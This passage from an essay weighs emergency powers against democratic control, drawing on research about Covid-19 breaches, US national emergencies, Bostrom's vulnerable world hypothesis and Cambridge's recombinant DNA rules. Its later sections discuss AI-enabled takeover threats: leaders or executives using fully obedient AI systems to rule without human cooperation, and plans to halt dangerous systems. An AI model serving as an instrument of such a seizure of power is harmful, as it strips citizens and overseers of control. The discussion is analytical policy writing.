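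Lührmann and Rooney allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, but it is hard to measure everything that makes a crisis dangerous. The first version of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse. That version covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the increase at 59%, so the size of the increase depends on the method.

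Counting declared emergencies also misses governments that rule by decree without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes India's government doing this through a series of presidential orders.

### Do stronger powers save lives?

Natural disasters are a fairly good test of emergency powers, because no government causes an earthquake to gain power. Economists compared deaths from disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each country's constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on what it gained by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They allowed for the number of people each disaster affected, population, income and other differences between countries.

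More people died where the constitution gave the executive more power. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this difference, while how easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear effect overall. The researchers suspect that some governments use their extra powers for purposes other than rescue, such as silencing critics.

They found no significant difference between disasters in which the government declared an emergency and those in which it did not, which fits this explanation badly. If wide powers go with as many extra deaths when they are never invoked as when they are used, the powers may not be the cause. Countries that grant wide powers also differ from others in ways that could matter. For instance, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries with a recent coup allow their governments more discretion in an emergency, and such countries may be bad at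 rescuing people for many other reasons.

The disaster study is therefore decent evidence that sweeping powers don't save many lives, but much weaker evidence that they kill people. It also combines very different powers. Taking over a private boat to reach flooded houses could save a family, but censorship seems unlikely to save anyone.

### Which governments broke the rules during Covid-19?

In the spring of 2020 alone, 99 governments declared emergencies over Covid-19. At V-Dem, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, tracked how 144 countries behaved between March 2020 and June 2021. They did not count a lockdown or a school closure as a breach of democratic standards in itself. They looked for seven kinds of abuse:

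- discrimination against a minority
- violation of rights that no emergency can suspend, such as freedom from torture
- violent enforcement
- measures with no time limit
- limits on the legislature
- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

| Breaches | Countries, March–June 2020 | Countries, April–June 2021 | Countries at their worst point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 | 13 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 | 30 |
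| Moderate | 59 | 42 | 57 |
| Major | 37 | 19 | 44 |

Most of the worst offenders were autocracies, but 35 democracies, including Belgium and the United States, also committed moderate or major breaches at some point. Media restrictions were the most common breach, and 98 countries imposed major ones.

Governments generally behaved better as the pandemic went on. The number with major breaches fell by about half in a year, which counts against the idea that governments never give up emergency powers. But 61 countries still had moderate or major breaches after more than a year, long enough for any parliament to meet and pass a law.

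*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) found that 51 countries imposed measures without a time limit during 2020, and that 43 had such measures in place that December. These figures do not show how many time-limited measures ended on schedule.

Elections recovered from the pandemic better than many people had feared. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on time. Most of the delays came in the first few months. Every democracy that postponed an election between January and August 2020 also agreed on a new date.

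### Did breaking the rules save lives?

Leaders often justified these abuses as necessary to control the virus. Edgell and colleagues tested this by comparing the severity of each country's breaches with its reported Covid-19 deaths in 2020, allowing for differences in health spending, age, respiratory disease and level of democracy. They found no relationship overall.

Some kinds of breach were associated with the number of reported deaths. Countries with violent enforcement reported more deaths, perhaps because brutality made people less willing to cooperate or because police became violent where people were already ignoring the rules. Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths. The researchers suspect that censorship hid some deaths, but they saw the same pattern in a smaller group of countries when they used a measure of deaths that is harder to falsify, so censorship may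 not be the whole explanation.

This research found no visible benefit from the abuses. It does not show whether lockdowns worked, because a government can commit no breach when it closes restaurants for a month, if parliament approves and journalists remain free to criticize the decision.

A broader claim is that autocracies handled the pandemic better because they could act without debate or opposition. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* describes several early studies that found more deaths in democracies, but these studies relied on death counts reported by the governments they were comparing. Belarus, for example, never reported more than 11 Covid-19 deaths a day before the middle of August 2021.

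Researchers can get around this problem by counting excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected from earlier years. If 10,000 people normally die in a country each month, but 13,000 die during a month of the pandemic, there are 3,000 excess deaths. If the government reports only 1,000 deaths from Covid-19 that month, the gap is 2,000. This doesn't prove that the government lied, because some of the 2,000 may have died of other illnesses when hospitals were full, and doctors may have lacked tests.

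Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, measured the gap between official Covid-19 deaths and excess deaths from March 2020 to December 2021 in 93 countries with reliable records of total deaths. They adjusted for factors such as infection rates, age, vaccination, income and the quality of public administration. Democracies had more official Covid-19 deaths, but the apparent advantage of autocracies disappeared in excess deaths. The gap was larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones by an average of 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month, which would be 6,350 more uncounted deaths a month in a country of 50 million.

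Democracies had somewhat fewer excess deaths, but the difference was only marginally significant, and it was not significant in a larger group of 158 countries that included estimated death totals. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a more robust link between democracy and lower excess mortality. Together, the studies give good reason to reject the idea that autocracies generally handle pandemics better, but not to assume that a democracy will do better in the next one.

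Some people probably died because democratic governments hesitated. Edgell and colleagues cite studies showing that more democratic countries were slower to impose lockdowns and close schools. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay quadruples them. But a government may hesitate even if it has all the legal power it needs, so more power would not necessarily make it faster. Neumayer and Plümper point out that secrecy also does harm, because when a government hides deaths, the virus seems less dangerous and people take fewer precautions.

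### American emergencies that last for decades

In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 makes each declaration expire after a year unless the president renews it. A sunset clause of this kind is weak because the person who holds the powers decides whether to keep them. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling took that power away. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

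The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. At least 47 were still in force, and half of those were more than 11 years old. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property. At least 30 others had ended, some quickly. One declared after Hurricane Katrina lasted less than two months.

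Congress has ended only one of the 91 emergencies, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023. It also voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts.

Most of the emergencies in this total are used to impose economic sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or terrorists, and few Americans would notice if they ended, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) criticizes emergency rule but writes that earlier presidents used these powers with restraint and that none had manufactured an emergency to subvert democracy. So a country can have badly designed emergency powers for decades without a disaster.

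However, that restraint was only a habit. According to Goitein, the 2019 border emergency was the first that a president declared expressly to get around Congress in a policy dispute. From 1981 until Trump returned to office in 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared that many in his first month back.

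The Patriot Act shows that Congress can also act quickly, and that laws passed quickly can last. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, and only one senator voted against it. Congress had set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The last of the temporary surveillance powers did not lapse until 2020.

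This complicates both sides of the argument about speed. If Congress can pass a major law in less than seven weeks, a president seldom needs to govern without Congress for longer than that. But frightened, hurried legislators may agree to powers they would otherwise have examined more carefully. The sunset clauses gave legislators a second chance to examine them, but they mostly kept the powers.

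### An emergency about electricity

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. That April, he relied on the declaration in an order to strengthen the electricity grid, and attributed rising demand partly to AI data centres. The declaration has therefore become one way for the government to secure electricity for AI without a new law from Congress.

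*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that federal agencies have also used the declaration to keep coal plants from retiring and to shorten environmental reviews of energy and mining projects. The declaration is enough on its own to lift some limits on how the president may direct investment in domestic industry under the Defense Production Act.

AI's demand for electricity is a real problem, but it grows over years, which gives Congress time to act. Diamond, who works at an environmental law centre, also argues that the government's other policies contradict its claim of an emergency. He says its hostility to renewable energy contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind power in 2025. The government could reply that coal plants run when the wind doesn't blow. That may be a good reason to prefer coal, but a country can debate it as ordinary energy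 policy.

Neither Congress nor the courts have ended the emergency. The Senate voted down a resolution to do so in February 2025, and Trump renewed the emergency for another year in January 2026. Diamond expects him to veto any bill that would reduce his powers.

California and other states sued, according to The Fulcrum, alleging that the order unlawfully fast-tracks fossil fuel projects. Courts often refuse to judge whether an emergency is genuine because they consider that a political question. They are more willing to decide whether a law allows what the president does with the powers. In February 2026, for example, the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs that Trump had imposed under a different emergency law. This review offers much less protection when the law requires only a declaration, as the Defense Production Act does.

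### Which safeguards help?

The best-supported safeguard is to limit what a government can do in an emergency and the grounds for declaring one. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and identified 115, or about 13%, as unlawful. Unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, unlawful ones were more common where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds.

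*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found a similar result for the pandemic, with more permissive emergency rules raising the risk that a government would act unlawfully. Together with the disaster study, this suggests that giving governments all the powers they need does not keep them within the law. All of this research compares countries that differ in many other ways, so it can't show how much a country would gain by tightening its constitution.

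Requiring others to approve a declaration has more mixed results. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that where declaring an emergency is harder, governments declare fewer after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil, when the danger of abuse is greater. A second legislative chamber didn't help either, since unlawful emergencies were more common in countries that had one.

Courts can make a difference in particular cases, but a ruling restrains a government only if officials will obey it or somebody can make them. When Lesotho's prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020, the High Court ruled within weeks that this was illegal, and parliament went back to work. Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, courts ruled three times against arbitrary detentions under Covid-19 rules, but President Bukele defied them,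 and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges involved.

Wider comparisons give conflicting results on how much the rule of law helps. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of research on the pandemic, cites a study in which countries with a stronger rule of law had a lower risk of democratic backsliding. But Bjørnskov and Voigt found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more likely in democracies and in countries with a better rule of law. Breaches may be easier to detect in those countries because they have independent judges and journalists. Those countries may also break a rule only briefly, which would count as an unlawful emergency but not as lasting damage to democracy.

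The evidence on time limits is even weaker. Edgell and colleagues found no clear link between a lack of time limits and Covid-19 deaths, but time limits are mainly meant to make governments give their powers back, which death counts can't measure. Presidents have renewed some American emergencies for decades, which suggests that the right to renew matters more than the expiry date.

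## What if the catastrophe could not be undone?

The hardest case for a democrat is a danger in which even one mistake would be irreversible. Dahl's point that a people can learn from its errors holds only if the people survive them. If voters permit research that leads to a pandemic with no survivors, nobody will be left to change the policy. The safeguards on emergency powers also work only if people survive the errors.

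### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

His example is an atomic bomb that is easy to make. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. A government that discovered this in the 1930s might have closed every physics department, but it could not have explained why without giving away the secret. Curious physicists would soon have worked it out. Once the method was public, somebody would have used it out of hatred,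 for ransom or just to see what would happen.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
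2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries think their vital security is at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Survivors could still hold elections, so the hypothesis covers many catastrophes that are not strictly irreversible. He mentions a separate version for existential catastrophes.

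He describes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable:

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| "Safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Strong global governance |
| "Worse global warming" | Many people each gain from doing a little harm, which adds up to a disaster | Global governance, so that every state enforces the rules |
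| "Surprising strangelets" | An experiment that seemed safe destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone else able to run the experiment is cautious too |

Policing would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each tried to release a virus that could kill billions, police who stopped 99% of them would miss 80. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, the police would have to cut each person's chance of success to about one in 800,000.

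Bostrom imagines a state that tries to get close to this. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted recordings for software to analyse. If the software detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can send a drone or the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone on Earth this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

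One country that refused to do this, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, could endanger all the others. A country's police also cannot stop their own government from striking first. Bostrom therefore thinks general protection also requires global governance strong enough to make states comply. It could come from cooperation among states or from a superpower able to impose its will.

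Bostrom doubts that the world could safely wait until the danger was obvious. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take many years to build, while a blogger might need only days to explain how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. Requiring several independent bodies to approve its use would be a partial safeguard.

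Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, without judging whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He suggests starting with modest steps, such as background checks on staff in certain laboratories.

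Even if Bostrom is right, it doesn't follow that experts should rule. His argument is about how much power governments need, not who should control them. He wants governments to be able to suppress acts that almost everybody strongly opposes, and an elected legislature should have little trouble forbidding those. Anyone arguing for rule by experts would also have to show that voters would refuse the necessary measures, and that experts would choose and use them better.

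Bostrom worries that people would refuse to support drastic preventive measures. If easily made nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few great cities, he expects the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such clear evidence, the public might never be willing to act. The problem is worst when explaining a danger would teach people how to cause it. A government could still brief a committee of legislators in secret, which would preserve some outside control, although voters could not judge the committee's decisions.

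### How vulnerable is the world?

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is reassuring if an attack takes a large, skilled team, but much less so if one person could carry it out. The essay also questions whether we must assume that technology will keep developing. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to "easy nukes" and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

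The scientist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such ruinous technologies are extremely unlikely even if governance stays weak. He then imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Carbon dioxide normally puts fires out, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to extract oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight. Until then, the inhabitants would have found the idea absurd. Similarly, the fact that we have not yet discovered a ruinous technology is only weak evidence that none exists. Nielsen wants to avoid irreversible catastrophe while keeping most of the benefits of liberal institutions and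 science, but admits that he struggles with how to do it.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic about existing institutions. They compare people who expect small errors to cause permanent catastrophe to Karl Marx, who identified harmful trends in early industrial capitalism but did not foresee how liberal societies would respond, for instance by creating welfare states. They expect markets and democracy to keep correcting errors in a world with advanced AI, though perhaps only after radical updates. The industrial revolution is a good example of a society improving as it goes, but no historical record could include a mistake that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

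### The danger of the cure

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, object in *Democratising Risk* (2024) to how other researchers define it and propose to deal with it. When the first version of the paper appeared in 2021, Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar one in Cambridge.

Critics argue that estimates of existential risk often contain hidden value judgements. Bostrom's definition includes both extinction and a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that people could achieve. By that definition, extinction in a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, but so would a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technological progress, a future many people would be delighted with.

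Other researchers define existential risk as the loss of humanity's "potential", which Cremer and Kemp think only makes the values harder to see. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. A voter who hears the number cannot tell how much of it is the chance that everyone dies and how much is the chance of losing a future the voter might not want. This criticism doesn't apply to estimates of extinction alone, since almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, as Cremer and Kemp accept.

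Their second objection is that existential-risk researchers neglect response risk, which climate scientists include in their assessments. A system like Bostrom's, for instance, could give an aspiring autocrat the tools needed to stay in power.

They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of responding to threats with draconian powers. The more people fear a threat, the easier it is to justify such powers, and few threats are more frightening than human extinction. Their main example is the nuclear threat, which led the United States to let one person order a nuclear attack and to hide much of its military policy. They also cite a finding that more people die in natural disasters where emergency powers are stronger, though that correlation may have other causes.

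Cremer and Kemp doubt that surveillance would be aimed at the right people. Armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states create most of the gravest dangers, and they often control the surveillance too. The objection is good if the danger is an arms race but weaker if it is a lone attacker with a homemade virus, the case that leads Bostrom to favor surveillance.

They would rather consider stopping some dangerous technologies altogether. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of weather modification and seems to have curtailed further research. Governments would probably find it harder to give up a weapon that promised a decisive advantage.

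Cremer and Kemp propose that deliberative assemblies examine proposals for reducing existential risk, and that a wider group of citizens, who will bear the risk, approve them before anyone acts. Their argument that diverse groups judge better relies partly on Hong and Page's model, which is a weak foundation. Their argument that voters act as a fail-safe is stronger, because ordinary citizens are very unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the prospects of a distant space-faring civilisation. But voters' caution could also block a worthwhile measure, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge complaints that the public is too risk-averse about nuclear power.

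Cremer announced the paper in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021). Members of the movement, which includes many existential-risk researchers, raised several objections. One commenter called the treatment of Bostrom very uncharitable, because he had discussed the dangers of surveillance at length and had not said that the hypothesis was true. Cremer replied that the important question was how readers would take his work, which he had published in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. Bostrom's caveats answer the charge that he recommended universal surveillance now, but they offer less protection against a politician who reads only the box.

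Another commenter said the paper ignored the case for "differential technological development", the idea that researchers should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. The same commenter said it also ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democracy. Future people have the most to lose from extinction and cannot vote, so a present majority could gamble with their lives. But guardians would not be answerable to future people either. A third commenter found it hard to see how Cremer and Kemp could oppose global governance and still expect rivals such as the United States and China to give up a valuable technology. This is a serious problem for their alternative, because bans need some way to make countries comply.

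Cremer also reports in the post that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared it would offend funders. Several funders replied there that they welcomed such criticism. If researchers believe, even mistakenly, that they could lose their jobs for dissenting, the public has less reason to treat their agreement as independent evidence.

### A sum for suspending democracy

Bostrom writes that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection against mass destruction. A simple comparison, with invented figures, shows what that would depend on. Suppose that suspending democratic control lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d* but brings a chance *e* of permanent autocracy. Let *w* be how bad permanent autocracy is compared with the catastrophe, so that 0.3 means 30% as bad. Finally, let *m* be the extra chance of catastrophe that arises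 because nobody can correct the rulers' mistakes. Suspension is worthwhile only if

*d* > *e* × *w* + *m*

| *d* | *e* | *w* | *m* | *e* × *w* + *m* | Is suspension worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10% | 0.3 | 0 | 3 points | No |
| 2 points | 10% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 point | Yes |
| 2 points | 10% | 0.1 | 1 point | 2 points | No, it only breaks even |
| 2 points | 10% | 1 | 0 | 10 points | No |

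The top two rows use the same forecasts and differ only in *w*, which is a moral judgement. No virologist or AI researcher can measure how much worse it is to die than to live under a dictator whom nobody can remove. Someone who worries about extinction may still choose a high *w*, even though an autocracy leaves people alive. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe too, and someone who thinks it is as bad as extinction should set *w* at 1. Suspension would then have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 points.

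It's also generous to assume that *m* is zero, because rulers who silence their critics lose some of the people most likely to notice a mistake.

So far, the only alternative to full suspension has been to do nothing. Suppose a narrower measure would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 points and bring only a 1% chance of permanent autocracy. With *w* at 0.1 and *m* at zero, its net benefit is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 points, compared with 2 − 1 = 1 point for full suspension. The narrower measure is better even though it prevents less, because gaining the last half-point of safety would greatly increase the chance of permanent autocracy.

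Some democrats reject such calculations altogether, partly because nobody knows the numbers. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight, and it is even harder to estimate how much suspending democracy would change that risk. Cremer and Kemp warn that a number can make personal intuitions look objective. The estimates may also come from the people who want the power.

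Very large values cause further trouble for expected-value calculations. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion expected lives, more than everyone now alive, and could seem to justify almost anything. Philosophers compare this to a con man who claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

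Estlund's argument raises a deeper objection, that even a correct calculation would not give the person who made it the authority to rule. On this view, political equality is a limit on what a government may do to get a good result, not just one more benefit to weigh.

Still, few democrats would keep to that limit whatever the consequences. If suspending elections for a month were certain to prevent extinction, most would suspend them. The calculation is most useful for testing arguments for suspending democracy, because anyone who makes one has to say how likely they think it is that they or their successors will refuse to give the power back.

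### Deciding before the crisis

Governments would still need to act quickly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that there is perhaps a 50% chance within five years of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. If better software drove it, a company would not need new chips or data centres, so outsiders might not notice. Davidson thinks progress, and the political crises it causes, could become about ten times faster, so a one-day delay in a government's decision would matter as much as a ten-day delay does now.

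Davidson considers handing decisions to one trusted leader extremely dangerous. He would prefer AI systems to advise governments and negotiate drafts between them, so that elected leaders could choose within a day. This could save a lot of time, but only if the leaders could tell that the systems represented them faithfully. He also wants countries to agree on the terms of a pause before they need one. Amodei's plan to slow frontier development addresses the same problem by giving legislatures longer to act.

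For sudden incidents, a legislature can authorise a narrow action in advance. A law might let a named agency order a company to stop training or running a particular system for 72 hours if the system was attacking other computers. The agency would have to publish the order, and the company could challenge it in court. The law would not let the agency read users' messages, detain anybody or use the system. By contrast, a law that allowed "all necessary measures" against dangerous AI might let the government seize the system and use it.

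Because a short halt does limited harm, officials can order one on weak evidence. Suppose that halting a swarm like the one Amodei fears would cost $2 billion and prevent $200 billion of damage if the threat is real. The halt is worth ordering if the chance that the threat is real is above 1%. If open-ended powers would prevent the same damage but cost the country the equivalent of $100 billion, they would be worth granting only if that chance were above 50%.

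Extreme speed weakens the argument for personal rule. If a swarm can spread in minutes, a minister who has to be woken is not much faster than a parliament. Somebody has to decide beforehand what will trigger a shutdown, and a legislature has time to do that. Automatic responses can be terrible, as the standing orders for a "full nuclear response" could have been. Unlike a missile launch, however, a data centre shutdown can be reversed if the alarm was false.

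A power to halt will not reach copies that people have already downloaded, or computers in a country that refuses to help. Officials also have to know that something is wrong before they can use it. Davidson wants companies to disclose far more about how they train and test their systems, which would help officials notice problems. A government could also abuse this power, for instance by shutting down a service just before an election because its opponents rely on it.

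### When a democracy holds the power

Advanced AI could also threaten a democracy even when its own government controls the technology. Davidson points out that leaders have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. A soldier must refuse an illegal order, and officials can question a dubious one or work slowly. But developers could build AI systems that obey completely. A president who replaced soldiers and civil servants with such systems could rule without anyone's cooperation, and a company's chief executive with millions of these systems might attempt something like a coup.

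This makes the risk of permanent autocracy greater than we would expect from history alone, because earlier dictators could lose the support of their armies. Davidson therefore argues that AI systems working for a government must refuse some orders. If the developer decided in private which ones, a company would gain a veto over an elected government, so a legislature should set those rules in public.

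*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) distinguishes giving many people access to artificial superintelligence from putting a democratic government in charge of it. Dickens argues that if one government controlled the only superintelligence, citizens would keep their civil liberties only as long as the people controlling the system allowed. Even if everybody could vote on what the system did, a majority could force its wishes on everyone else.

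Dickens sketches a gradual way to keep power balanced. A developer gives everyone a personal AI assistant that is not superintelligent, then repeats this with slightly better versions. Each new version must be too weak to defeat all the existing assistants combined, so that a developer who kept it for themselves could not win a conflict with everybody else. He gives this plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of working. It would also put powerful tools in the hands of the apocalyptic residual, which is a serious problem if attacking is easier than defending.

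Dickens would much prefer that major countries sign a treaty not to build dangerous AI. He argues that the gradual plan would be no easier than a treaty, because it would also need a binding international agreement, chip monitoring and something like a remote switch to shut down the data centres of a country that broke the rules.

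## How can towns and nations control a technology democratically?

A town usually has a say in what people build on its land and pour into its sewers, though it cannot decide what a company may invent. In 1976 and 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, used such local powers to set the terms on which Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could combine genes from different species.

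### Gene splicing in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms, often by putting a foreign gene into bacteria. In 1974 many molecular biologists agreed to put off some of the riskier experiments, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to discuss safety. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its guidelines of June 1976 largely on that meeting. The guidelines ranked laboratories by physical containment, from P1 (the least) to P4 (the most).

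When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, it announced a public meeting about the construction in a local paper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). But several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory was unsafe. A city councillor came to watch the university's internal debate, and a cover story in a local weekly soon reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

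Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Time's *Doomsday* quotes his warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". He also asked, more sensibly, whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any city. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the research was safe, he replied that the city's sewers overflowed into the Charles River, where he had seen huge numbers of dead fish as a boy.

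After two crowded hearings, the council voted 5–4 in July 1976 for a three-month moratorium. *Current Opinion*, by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who had campaigned on the issue, reports that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments, but Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant DNA work. The council extended the moratorium twice, to a total of seven months.

The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would try to win over the neutral members. He rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute had started among scientists, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side. He picked residents instead, including a nun who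 worked for a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a specialist in infectious diseases, and a businessman and former mayor. The board could demand reports from the universities' safety committees, see laboratory plans and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants.

Sullivan could have picked people likely to give the answer he wanted, which is a good reason to choose such a board by lot. At least one member did have prior views, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who had links to Science for the People.

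Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reports that the board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. The scientists who favoured the research presented a more polished case, and the existing data supported them. The board considered only the risks and benefits to the city, not the philosophical questions about genetic engineering. It thought its members had one advantage over biologists, because biologists might worry that their institutions would lose grants and colleagues under a ban.

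The board agreed unanimously to allow P3 research under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. In *DNA, Eventually*, a Harvard Crimson report, Dalton found scientists on both sides impressed. George Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, had one reservation, which was that the precautions would have been strict enough for P4 experiments.

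The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the advice into law:

- P3 experiments had to use a weakened host organism, certified as unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.
- Universities had to train staff, test organisms for resistance to antibiotics, check whether any had got into workers' bodies and report unusual illnesses.
- Each university's safety committee needed a member from the community, approved by the city.
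- A new city committee could inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed more containment than this.

The council passed it in February 1977 by a recorded vote of nine to none, although Time wrote that the council "overrode" Vellucci.

The rules delayed some researchers. David Baltimore, a Nobel prizewinner at MIT, complained that the rules banned work the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." The city's health commissioner had little sympathy. He thought that if no organism was safe enough for an experiment, biologists had a reason to create one.

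The scientists stayed irritated, but enforcement lapsed. By 1979 the city's committee had lost too many members to function, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. This came to light when Biogen, a biotechnology company looking for a site, wrote to the city.

Biogen helped to write new rules rather than try to exploit the gap. Its managers preferred strict, settled regulation to the uncertainty in neighbouring cities, where the public argument had not yet happened. The company accepted inspections and health monitoring and promised to sterilise its waste. In return, the city dropped the idea of a full annual public review of the company's permit. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. It faced 200 worried residents and a board of aldermen unwilling to issue a permit, and eventually moved to Cambridge.

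Some of this looks like capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Sullivan told the revived committee that its job was "not to obstruct" biotechnology. According to the Genetics Institute's chief executive, Vellucci privately told him he would "roast" the company at a public hearing but wanted it in the city. Voters could not have known about this private assurance. But the companies took on real costs, and the council passed the new rules openly, by eight votes to one.

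By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the region had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. Scheffler argues that stable local regulation helped the industry grow. Companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so it is hard to say how much the regulation helped, but it did not drive the industry away.

Cambridge could control its own laboratories but not research done elsewhere. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared delay, so he did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. An organism that escaped from a laboratory outside the city could also have spread into Cambridge.

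### Voting on data centres

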